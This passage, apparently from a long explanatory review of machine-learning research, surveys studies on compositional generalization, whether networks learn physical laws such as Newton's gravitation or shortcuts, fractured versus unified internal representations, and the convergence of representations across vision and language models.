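| **First sign +** | +1 | −1 |
| **First sign −** | −1 | not seen |

A learner that adds will predict (−1) + (−1) − (+1) = −3 for the last cell, where the correct value is +1. It fits the three known cells perfectly, so its training data can't reveal the mistake. As with the even and odd rules, the learner's inductive bias determines its prediction.

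### Which rules can a simple learner extend?

In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) show that a whole class of learners has this bias towards sums. They study kernel machines, the idealization that Perin and Deny used for rotated digits, and assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. A red circle is then as similar to a blue circle as to a red square. They regard this as the best case for compositional generalization.

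They prove that the machine's output is always a sum, with one term for each part and one for each combination of parts that occurred in training. For an input with parts $a$ and $b$, this gives

$$f(a,b) = f_1(a) + f_2(b) + f_{12}(a,b).$$

The last term lets the machine fit any training data. But it is missing for a new pair, which leaves only $f_1(a) + f_2(b)$. For inputs with two parts, the machine can therefore extend a rule to new pairs only if the rule is a sum of this form.

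This rules out some basic reasoning, such as inferring that A goes with C from "A goes with B" and "B goes with C". Suppose A, B and C belong to one group and D, E and F to another. To judge correctly which new pairs belong together, the machine must give high sums to A–C and D–F and low sums to A–F and D–C. But the two high sums add up to $f_1(A) + f_2(C) + f_1(D) + f_2(F)$, and so do the two low ones, so this is impossible. The machine can still infer that A beats C from "A beats B" and "B beats C", by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other.

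Rules that depend on context are possible but fragile. For example, a task might involve sorting objects into two boxes, by shape when a light is green and by colour when it is red. Three of the six shapes and three of the six colours indicate box 1. An object with a new pairing of shape and colour still contains familiar pairs of light with shape or colour, such as green light with square, so the sum has terms that can encode the right answer.

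Whether the machine finds those terms depends on the training data. If the data leave out all nine pairings in which the shape indicates box 2 and the colour box 1, the rule "green means box 1, red means box 2" is right on two thirds of the remaining 27, so the machine may learn it as a shortcut. The rule is wrong on all nine missing pairings. Lippl and Stachenfeld found that each kernel machine scored either 100% or 0% on the missing pairings, depending on its architecture. When only four pairings were missing, the shortcut was right on just 9/16 of the remaining pairings, and a much wider range of architectures succeeded.

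Even when a rule is a sum, the machine may partly memorize its examples, which Lippl and Stachenfeld call a memorization leak. Suppose the task is to add two numbers from −4 to 4, and the training set contains every pair in which at least one number comes from a chosen set of $p$ values that average zero. If $S$ is the share of the representation devoted to each single number, and the remaining $1 - 2S$ encodes the pair as a whole, then the machine multiplies every new sum by

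$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}.$$

With $S = 0.4$ and only pairs that include 0 in training ($p = 1$), $m$ is about 0.67, so the machine's answer to 3 + 4 is about 4.7. With $p = 3$, the answer rises to 6. The machine's answers to new pairs are too small because it learns part of each training answer as specific to that pair, and that part does not transfer.

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on ordinary deep networks, using pairs of MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photos in which each category stood for a number. As predicted, the networks' answers to new sums were too small by a roughly constant factor. Training on more varied pairs reduced this shortfall. Moving the two digits further apart also helped convolutional networks, probably because their local filters then encoded the digits more separately. On the context task, networks did better than chance when few pairings were missing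 and worse than chance when the whole block was missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test the theory on large language models, and it gives no numerical bounds for deep networks.

A network with the right structure can learn products too. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), Li gives an example with three binary inputs, where the answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Writing 0 as +1 and 1 as −1 turns this into a product. Training covers every case except 100 and 110. Suppose the network combines the first two inputs, then combines the result with the third. Training has already given the first step 10 (in 101) and 11 (in 111), and the second step both possible results with a final 0 (in 010 and 000). On 100 and 110, each step therefore receives an input it was trained on, although the whole input is new.

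This works only if the first step gives the same result for 10 as for 01. If it used a different code for each, the second step would never have been trained on the code for 10 with a final 0. Li proves that a network will succeed on new combinations if its steps match those of the task and its intermediate results keep only the distinctions the task needs. To get this guarantee, an engineer has to know the task's structure in advance. But small transformers correctly predicted missing cases of the same odd-or-even rule in the cellular automaton without anyone building such steps into them.

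### Billions of strings from 96 rules

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model, one of the artificial grammars in Favero's thesis, which can be used to study composition at many levels. The grammar is random, and its main settings are the vocabulary size, the branching factor, the number of synonyms and the number of levels. In a 2026 version, the vocabulary has six symbols at each level. A string starts as a single symbol, which is replaced by a pair of lower-level symbols (a branching factor of two). Each symbol has four interchangeable pairs, called synonyms, and no two symbols share a pair. Repeating the replacement for every symbol over four levels produces a string of 16 symbols. This takes 15 choices between four synonyms, so the grammar's 96 rules can generate $6 \times 4^{15}$, or about 6.4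 billion, strings.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained networks to identify the symbol at the top of the hierarchy from the finished string. The number of examples that deep networks needed was about

$$P^* \approx n_c\,m^L,$$

where $n_c$ is the number of possible top symbols, $m$ the number of synonyms and $L$ the number of levels. With the settings above, this is $6 \times 4^4 = 1{,}536$. Adding a level doubles the length of the strings to 32 and raises the number of legal strings to about $2.8 \times 10^{19}$, but the number of examples needed only quadruples. For a network with a single hidden layer, the number needed grows in proportion to the number of possible strings.

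Deep networks do so well because synonyms, meaning pairs that stand for the same higher-level symbol, have the same correlation with the symbol at the top. Once there are enough examples to distinguish these correlations from chance, a network can represent synonymous pairs with the same symbol. Doing this for every pair in effect halves the length of the string, and the network can then repeat the process at the next level. Cagnetta and colleagues found that at about $P^*$ examples, swapping synonyms stopped affecting the activity in the networks' deeper layers.

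In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models to generate strings that follow a grammar. The models produced new legal strings after training on about 20,000 examples, or one in every 320,000 legal strings. Only about one in 440 random strings of 16 symbols obeys the grammar, so chance can't explain this result.

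These strings are new, but they follow the same grammar as the training strings. On average, each top-level rule appears about 830 times in the training set, and each bottom-level rule about 6,700 times. The training distribution could have produced any of the new strings, so they are in-distribution. The result shows how efficiently a network can learn from compositional data, but it is not evidence about what the network would do if the grammar changed.

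The ability can also fade as training continues. The models later began to copy their training strings. Shortly before that, they overused the most common substrings, a milder form of copying that resembles the patch mosaics of image generators. The share of legal strings also fell for a while. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found a similar period of overuse in models trained on photos of faces.

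There is some evidence that real data resemble these grammars. Favero's theory of how diffusion models compose such strings predicts an abrupt change (a phase transition) during generation, and experiments with image and text models confirmed this prediction.

### More data or more combinations?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) point out in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that even LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as "melted apple". They trained networks to name two attributes of an image, such as a digit and its colour, while withholding some combinations. In one test, each attribute had three options and the networks trained on six of the nine combinations. By the café's arithmetic, five well-chosen ones would have been enough. The networks were almost perfect on familiar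 combinations, but on new ones their accuracy at naming digits fell by about 78%. Accuracy on some other attributes fell by only 3% to 17%.

Uselis and colleagues then gave the networks four times as many images without adding any combinations, and accuracy on new combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on familiar ones. But in this test, each option appeared in only one combination. If every red digit is a 3 and every 3 is red, a network can't learn which label refers to the colour, however many images it sees. The test therefore doesn't show whether more images help when the combinations are more informative.

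Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained image generators to draw a requested shape in a requested colour. With the total number of images fixed, training on more combinations consistently improved accuracy on new ones, even though each combination had fewer images. Adding images of the same combinations brought no consistent gain. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, accuracy on new combinations was about 40%. With four colours it was between 59% and 100%, and with six or more it was 100%. Six colours are three quarters of a palette of eight but only three eighths of a palette of 16, so a model may need to see a smaller share of the possible combinations when there are more of them.

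Variety did not help with every pair of skills. When Sethi and colleagues asked for a certain number of a certain shape, the generators got the shape right only 10% of the time on new combinations, even after training on three quarters of the possible combinations. In most of the pictures, objects touched and merged.

A robot experiment also suggests that a larger vocabulary helps with new combinations. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to follow commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, and practised a third of the possible commands. They succeeded on 85.1% of the unpractised commands when the vocabulary had 17 words, but only 29% when it had 11. The robots with the smaller vocabulary also practised fewer commands, so the experiment does not separate the effect of vocabulary size from the effect of the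 number of commands practised.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) make the strongest case for scale in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*. They built large families of tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set, and trained plain fully connected networks on some of the tasks. As the number of training tasks and the size of the networks grew, performance on new tasks became nearly perfect. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, $r^2$ on new tasks was between 0.95 and 1, no matter how they described the tasks to the network. They also proved that the number of neurons needed to approximate the tasks grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorizing every combination would take exponentially many. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but not that training will find it.

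The paper was originally titled *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, but its experiments support the weaker wording of the later title. The networks did much worse when a module was missing from training or when some modules never appeared together with the rest, as with the café's 13 prices. Performance also dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were especially common.

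Redhardt and colleagues scaled up their data by adding *different* tasks, which is what Uselis and colleagues mean by diversity, so the two groups disagree less than they seem to. The effect of network size is less settled. On visual puzzles, *COGITAO* (2025) found that networks with 25 million parameters were not significantly better at new combinations than networks with 1 million. These are small networks, each trained on 100,000 examples, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit at larger scales. Early language benchmarks such as SCAN, which used simple commands like "jump twice", left a similar question open. In 2020, *-CFQ* found that new combinations remained difficult at every size of training set, although more data kept helping.

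### Representations that add up

The networks that succeed tend to represent combinations linearly, so the vector for a red square is the sum of a vector for "red" and a vector for "square". As with the café's prices, the vector for a blue square then equals the vector for a blue circle plus the vector for a red square minus the vector for a red circle. Uselis and colleagues proved that if a representation is exactly linear and the vectors for different options are sufficiently independent, a classifier needs only two combinations per option to get all the others right.

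Forming such a representation takes much more data. With fewer than 10% of the combinations in training, the networks' activity did not encode even the individual attributes well. With 25% to 75%, it encoded them clearly, but accuracy on new combinations was only 60% to 80%. With more than 75%, the representations became strongly linear and accuracy passed 90% on most of the datasets. The theoretical saving in data therefore applies only to a network that already has the right representation, and these networks needed most of the grid in training to acquire it.

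In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue that linearity is necessary as well as helpful. They consider classifiers that read each attribute from a fixed representation. These classifiers must be right on every combination and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they learned from. For attributes with two options, they prove that the representation must then be linear and that the directions for different attributes must be orthogonal (at right angles). If changing an object's colour also moved its vector along the direction that separates squares from circles, the change would disturb judgments of shape.

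The test covered three families of large vision models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with text, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Its score, $r^2$, measures how closely sums of attribute vectors reproduce the representations. A fractured representation, which encodes the same concept differently in different contexts, would score low.

| Measure | Trained models | Random baseline | Ideal |
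|---|---|---|---|
| Linearity ($r^2$) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 | 1 |
| Overlap between directions for different attributes (cosine similarity) | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 | 0 |

The models' representations are close to orthogonal but only partly linear. Models with more linear representations were also more accurate on new combinations, though this is a correlation. The word "requires" in the paper's title refers to a strict ideal in which a classifier gives exactly the same probabilities after every possible retraining. A classifier can be right about a new combination without meeting that standard, so partial linearity may often be enough.

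Redhardt and colleagues also found that when their networks succeeded on new tasks, a linear formula could recover the modules from the networks' internal activity. When the networks failed, the modules were harder to recover from the deeper layers, even if the input had listed them outright. In four image generators, how easily the requested parts could be recovered accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success between types of prompt, such as animals that wear clothes and have food for eyes.

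A linear representation makes the parts of a new combination easy to read, but the network must still combine them correctly. A network could identify both signs and still add them when it should multiply them.

### Language models and longer tasks

Language models can now solve some problems that people can't, but *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes them as still unreliable at combining familiar skills to solve new problems. An earlier paper, *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?* (2024), found that larger models did better on combined tasks whose parts separate cleanly.

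Zhang and colleagues moved some of the work of combining skills out of the network and into a harness, the software that controls what a language model reads and does at each step. In their preferred harness, the model writes a program that can divide a long text into pieces and send each piece to a fresh copy of a language model. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on short tasks, with and without this harness, and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. With the harness, performance on the long tasks rose in step with performance on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones.

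The explanation resembles Li's three-input example. The whole task is unfamiliar, but each call to the model involves a familiar kind of piece. The way the task is divided still has to suit longer tasks. With another harness, the model learned habits, such as reading fixed portions of the text, that worked on short tasks but often failed on long ones. These results are good evidence that a system containing a language model can generalize compositionally, but weaker evidence that the network can do so alone.

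### When one of the parts is new

Compositional structure helps little when a task needs a part that was missing from training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training language models on basic skills with one-dimensional data did not transfer strongly to harder tasks that also needed skills the models had not practised.

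Sethi and colleagues' image generators also struggled outside their training range. After learning to draw circles with radii of 5 to 20 pixels, they could draw one with a radius of 24 pixels but failed at 27 and above. After learning to draw two to seven objects, they drew the right number only 52.5% of the time when asked for zero, one, eight or nine.

An unfamiliar part can also cause errors in the familiar ones. In generators that controlled both position and size, asking for a position outside the training range reduced accuracy on size from almost 100% to 8.9%, even though the requested sizes were familiar. Asking for an unfamiliar size did not affect accuracy on position. So a network's errors won't necessarily be confined to the unfamiliar part, even when the task has separate parts.

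## Do networks find the law behind the data or rules of thumb that fit it?

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, a rule that predicts their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation that also explains tides and falling apples. A network that predicts orbits well might have learned Kepler's rule, Newton's law or a set of shortcuts that happens to fit the same data. All three would predict nearly the same planetary positions for next week, but they would give very different answers to a new kind of question.

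Vafa and colleagues simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions on solar systems it had not seen had an $r^2$ above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stays where it is.

They then fine-tuned the network, meaning that they trained it a little further on a new task. The task was to give the gravitational force on each planet, which according to Newton is

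$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its sun and $r$ is the distance between them. After learning from 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a short formula that matched its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense as physics. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, so distance made no difference at all. A very simple learner that received the true masses, positions and velocities produced Newton's law on all five samples, so the fine-tuning data were good enough to reveal it.

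### Same state, same answer

Force is only one quantity, and a network might fail on it for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It requires a proposed description of the world as a set of states. In their simplest example, a counter starts at the left end of a row of five squares and moves left, right or not at all at each step. The state is the square the counter is on. The histories "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square, so they lead to the same state.

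The researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 labelled histories. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and look at the network's answers for other histories. If $\phi(x)$ is the state that history $x$ leads to and $\hat{m}(x)$ is the network's answer, the two scores are

$$R = P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big),$$
$$D = 1 - P\big(\hat{m}(x) = \hat{m}(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

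$R$ is high if histories in the same state get the same answer, and $D$ is high if histories in different states tend to get different answers. Both scores are needed because a network that always answers 1 has a perfect $R$. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

They also tried the board game Othello, where the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board. The table compares a transformer with an LSTM, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size memory.

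| Network and task | Top predictions that are legal moves | $R$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, five squares | 100% | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| LSTM, five squares | 100% | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, Othello | 99.9% | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, Othello | 99.6% | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The networks therefore played almost perfectly even though they captured the state poorly. One reason is that different states can allow the same next moves. The counter can go either way from the second, third and fourth squares, and many pairs of Othello boards have the same legal moves. Training on the next move does little to make a network separate such states. In Othello, the transformer's $D$ was 0.46 for boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to reconstruct the board, the results were often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal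 moves.

This may also explain why the LSTM did better on the row of squares. A transformer can look back at the whole history at every step and work out again whether the counter is at an end, whereas an LSTM can't, so it has to keep track of the exact square in its memory.

The networks had still learned a good deal about the board. After fine-tuning on a new task, identifying which colour had more pieces, the Othello transformer was 95.6% accurate, compared with 75.4% for an identical network that had never trained on Othello. Networks that scored higher on the probe also tended to do better on such tasks. Low scores on the probe are therefore evidence of an incomplete model of the game rather than no model.

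### Ellipses or forces?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to specific design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token, with a random starting vector. Before training, the vectors of neighbouring intervals were therefore no more alike than those of distant ones. Training only partly fixed this. The direction in the token vectors that best matched true position had an $r^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted this way broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network needs a planet's accurate position to work out its distance from the sun, and it needs that distance to calculate the force.

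More data improves the map, but finer intervals require more of it. In experiments on simple waves, the shortfall from a perfect map was proportional to $V^{1.33}/D^{1.15}$, where $V$ is the number of intervals and $D$ the amount of training data. Doubling the number of intervals therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

The obvious remedy is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that built up as the network predicted from its own predictions, until the planet crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to tolerate such errors. After tuning, numbers worked better than tokens at every dataset size.

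These changes produced Kepler's solution. Newton's appeared only when Liu and colleagues also cut the network's view of the past from 100 positions to two. Two are enough because gravity acts locally in time. If $\vec{r}_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $M$ is the sun's mass, then for short steps

$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\Delta t^2}{\lVert \vec{r}_t \rVert^3}\,\vec{r}_t.$$

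The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last adds the sun's pull. To tell the solutions apart, Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which measure how accurately a weighted sum of a network's internal activity reproduces some quantity.

| Positions the network can see | $r^2$ for the force | $r^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
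| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also made more accurate long-range predictions, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise. An engineer who chose between the two networks by their accuracy on orbits would therefore pick the Keplerian one.

Which solution a network learns matters on other problems. If a second sun is added, the planet no longer follows an ellipse, but the force from each sun still obeys the same law, and the two forces add. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network needs the force-based solution to handle situations far outside its training data. The ellipse is still a real regularity, exact for one planet and one sun, but it applies to fewer situations than the force law.

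The reply explains the poor map convincingly, but it is weaker evidence that the network limited to two positions had learned Newton's law. Every orbit in this dataset had the same value of $GM$, so the pull depended only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa and colleagues varied the masses in their simulations. A linear probe can show that a network contains information, but fine-tuning on a new task is a better test of whether the network can use it. The decisive step was limiting the window to two positions, and the people who chose that limit already knew that two were enough. As with locality in image generators, what the network learned depended on both the data and the architecture.

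### Two skulls

Probing for forces works because physicists know what to look for. A network's internal organization is harder to judge when nobody knows the right answer in advance. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to organize networks badly even when their outputs are perfect. They call the result a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that a single idea, such as addition, is split into separate mechanisms for different contexts. "Entangled" means that things that should be independent interfere with each other, so changing a person's hair colour in a picture might also change the trees behind them. Their ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each idea and no interference.

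Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Each picture comes from its own small network, which turns a pixel's coordinates into a colour. The picture therefore shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can draw the activity of each hidden neuron as a picture too.

One of the bred pictures is a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layout as the bred one, starting from random weights and using the usual method, to draw the same skull. The two skulls look identical, but the networks differ inside. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and particular neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network has 12 layers of irregular patches, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing one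 weight in the bred network might open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network smears the picture. The comparison gave similar results for a butterfly and an apple.

One objection is that the trained network might look tidy if we examined combinations of neurons instead of single ones, since the meaningful features may be combinations. Kumar and colleagues tried other combinations and also changed many weights at once in random directions, and the contrast remained. A more serious objection is that training on a single picture does little to favor a network that represents symmetry. Storing the symmetry once could be more efficient for a network that had to draw thousands of faces. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility and leave the experiment to others.

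In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) argue that a network's internal structure matters even when its output is right, because it affects what happens when training continues. They built networks by hand to compute $y = |x|$ in a unified way, with a single weight $k$ setting the slope on both sides, as in $y = k|x|$. They then trained both these and ordinary networks on positive $x$ only, moving the slope away from 1 and back many times. The ordinary networks lost much more of their accuracy on negative $x$. The same happened with Picbreeder pictures. The unified networks' advantage depended on changing the slope in small steps, because a large jump could break them too.

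Entanglement seems to cause the damage here. A network with wholly separate mechanisms for positive and negative $x$ would be fractured, yet training on one side would leave the other unchanged. A unified representation can also be wrong. Lehman and Stanley point out that between −1 and 1, $|x|$ is identical to one section of a repeating zigzag. A network could represent either function neatly, but the two differ everywhere outside that range, much like "green" and "grue".

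### Can ordinary training do better?

Two further studies suggest that fracture is common but avoidable. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) scored networks by changing one weight at a time and using a vision model to check whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. In the bred networks, 57% to 86% of the weights passed this test. Networks trained in the ordinary way and then stripped of surplus weights by standard methods scored zero. With the best training method, removing neurons that duplicated others raised the score to 18–28%, but only at certain depths, which varied by picture. The score is crude because a weight that does almost nothing also passes.

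Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, added a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and penalized the first when the compression failed. With some random seeds, this made a butterfly network's neurons visibly more regular. They also tested a small transformer on division modulo 97, a task on which networks usually memorize the training examples long before they generalize. With weight decay alone, the median run took 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems, compared with 8,000 for the best version of the compressor.

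This links regular representations to generalization, although part of the compressor's benefit may come just from forcing the activity into fewer dimensions. In some settings, a compressor with fixed random weights, which had learned nothing about regularity, still cut the number of steps by more than half.

### Evidence from large language models

Kumar and colleagues looked for signs of fracture in the behaviour of large models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but got 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese wrong every time. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. It may have learned a single method of adding, or just more separate methods that cover more cases, and we can't tell which from its answers. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. That might be fracture, or the model may have been worse at drawing apes' hands.

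Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes", and asked it to predict the rest. Within one solar system the masses are fixed, so the force times the squared distance is constant, and one known value is enough to calculate the others. Most of the predictions were still poor. Newton's law surely appeared many times in the models' training data, so they probably failed to recognize that it applied.

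More direct evidence comes from inside smaller language models. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) examines whether a model stores a fact once, whatever the form of the question. The study tested two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, throughout training on 230 facts in six formats, such as open questions, multiple choice and filling in a blank. If there were a single store, a model that could give a fact in one format should also give it in any other format it had mastered. That prediction failed in 48% of cases for the smaller model and 50% for the larger.

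Part of the failure occurs because some formats require less knowledge than others. Picking Paris from a list of four cities takes less knowledge than naming it unprompted, and facts that first appeared in multiple-choice form were the least likely to carry over. Elhelo and colleagues therefore also searched four models for small sets of neurons and attention heads that mattered for one fact in one format. In one dataset of facts about official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy in that format by 29% to 89%, but by at most 8% for the same fact in other formats. The search favored sets that mainly affected one format, so the results show that format-specific components exist but not how much the formats also share.

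Step-by-step reasoning partly made up for having separate parts for different formats. In one model, switching off the parts for a given format reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered at once, and by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also made accuracy depend more on the parts for other formats, which suggests that the model was using several of them. A model can therefore behave more consistently than we would expect from its separate mechanisms.

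For the leading models, the evidence is indirect and mixed. Sheppard and colleagues note that interpretability researchers have found orderly geometric patterns in how language models represent colours, counting and the days of the week, which look like unified concepts. But they also cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to a prompt that didn't alter its meaning. They suggest that models may form unified representations of subjects with plenty of training data and fractured ones where data are scarce, and they call for better measures of fracture. Elhelo and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this idea, because they found separate parts even for facts such as national capitals, which training data cover about as well as any facts.

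## Do separately trained models come to represent things in the same way?

A network encodes each input as a vector of internal activity, called a representation. If representations reflect the structure of the data, separately trained networks should encode the same inputs in similar ways. This should apply even to one network trained only on photographs and another trained only on text, as long as both kinds of data describe the same world.

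Researchers can't compare the vectors directly, because one network may use 768 numbers where another uses 4,096, and the numbers have no common order. They compare similarities between inputs instead. Suppose a vision network encodes 1,024 photos and a language model encodes their captions. For each photo, we list the ten photos with the closest vectors, and for its caption, the ten closest captions. If three of the ten photos have their captions on the other list, the overlap is 0.3. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average overlap over all $n$ photos:

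$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k},$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the lists of the $k$ nearest neighbours of item $i$ in the two networks. Identical representations score 1. Unrelated ones score $k/(n-1)$ on average, which is about 0.01 here.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. The shadows correspond to the photos and sentences that networks are trained on.

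Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with varied designs, data and training objectives. The networks that solved the most visual tasks had similar representations, while those of weaker networks varied more. They then compared vision networks with language models, using images and captions from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, they checked how many of the same examples both models represented as its nearest neighbours. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with a vision network's. But the overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, and they left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

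"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts convergence partly because few representations work well for many tasks, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to form the best representation, and a bias towards simple solutions should steer them away from needlessly complicated ones. Kumar and colleagues' two skull networks differed greatly inside, but each was trained to produce only one picture, so neither was under pressure from many tasks. The simplicity argument is weaker, because the rule that transformers tended to learn in the bracket experiment depended on how many layers they had.

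Huh and colleagues also describe what the shared representation might be. In their idealized world, a series of events takes place, and each event has exactly one image and one description. A learner sees pairs of observations and judges whether they occurred close together in time. Its best strategy is to make the similarity of two observations $a$ and $b$ equal, up to a constant, to their pointwise mutual information:

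$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}.$$

This is zero if $a$ and $b$ occur together as often as they would by chance. If lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of time windows and both occur in 0.5%, they coincide 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the value is $\log 50 \approx 3.9$. Each event has one image and one description, so these probabilities are the same for images and for text, and both learners arrive at the same table of similarities.

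Huh and colleagues used how often colours occur near each other in photos to work out how similar the colours are, then compared the result with colour similarities in language models. The two sets of similarities were roughly the same, and both resembled the way people perceive colours.

But real images and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues point out that no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect image and language models to agree only to the extent that images and text share information. They also accept that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge, and that some convergence may come from researchers' shared habits and hardware.

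### Why the months form a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives a more specific prediction from symmetry. It starts from the observation that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. January and February, for example, are as closely linked as June and July. Shifting every month by the same amount therefore leaves the statistics almost unchanged.

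The four seasons show what follows. Suppose a season has similarity 1 to itself, 0.5 to each neighbouring season and 0.2 to the opposite one:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Winter** | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| **Spring** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **Summer** | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Autumn** | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

This table is circulant, like the one for rotated digits, so its eigenvectors are again waves:

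| Values for winter, spring, summer, autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2 |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 (a cosine) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 (a sine) | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2 |

A simple word-embedding model gives each word a vector and adjusts the vectors until their dot products match the table. Each eigenvector, scaled to length 1 and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, then supplies one coordinate of every word's vector. The first coordinate is the same for all four seasons, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two eigenvectors with equal eigenvalues put winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63), evenly spaced on a circle. The last coordinate raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle shape.

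With twelve months, there are more waves, but the slowest pair still has the largest amplitude once the constant term is removed, so a two-dimensional plot of the main directions shows a circle. The faster waves add ripples. Karkada and colleagues proved this for word-embedding models and found the predicted shape in embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the transformer Gemma 2 2B. Historical years form an open curve because they don't repeat in a cycle as months do. For US states, the main directions vary gradually across the map.

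Training on the same data can also give models the same distortions. In the Wikipedia embeddings, the curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those wars. Another model trained on the same articles would probably have the same kinks.

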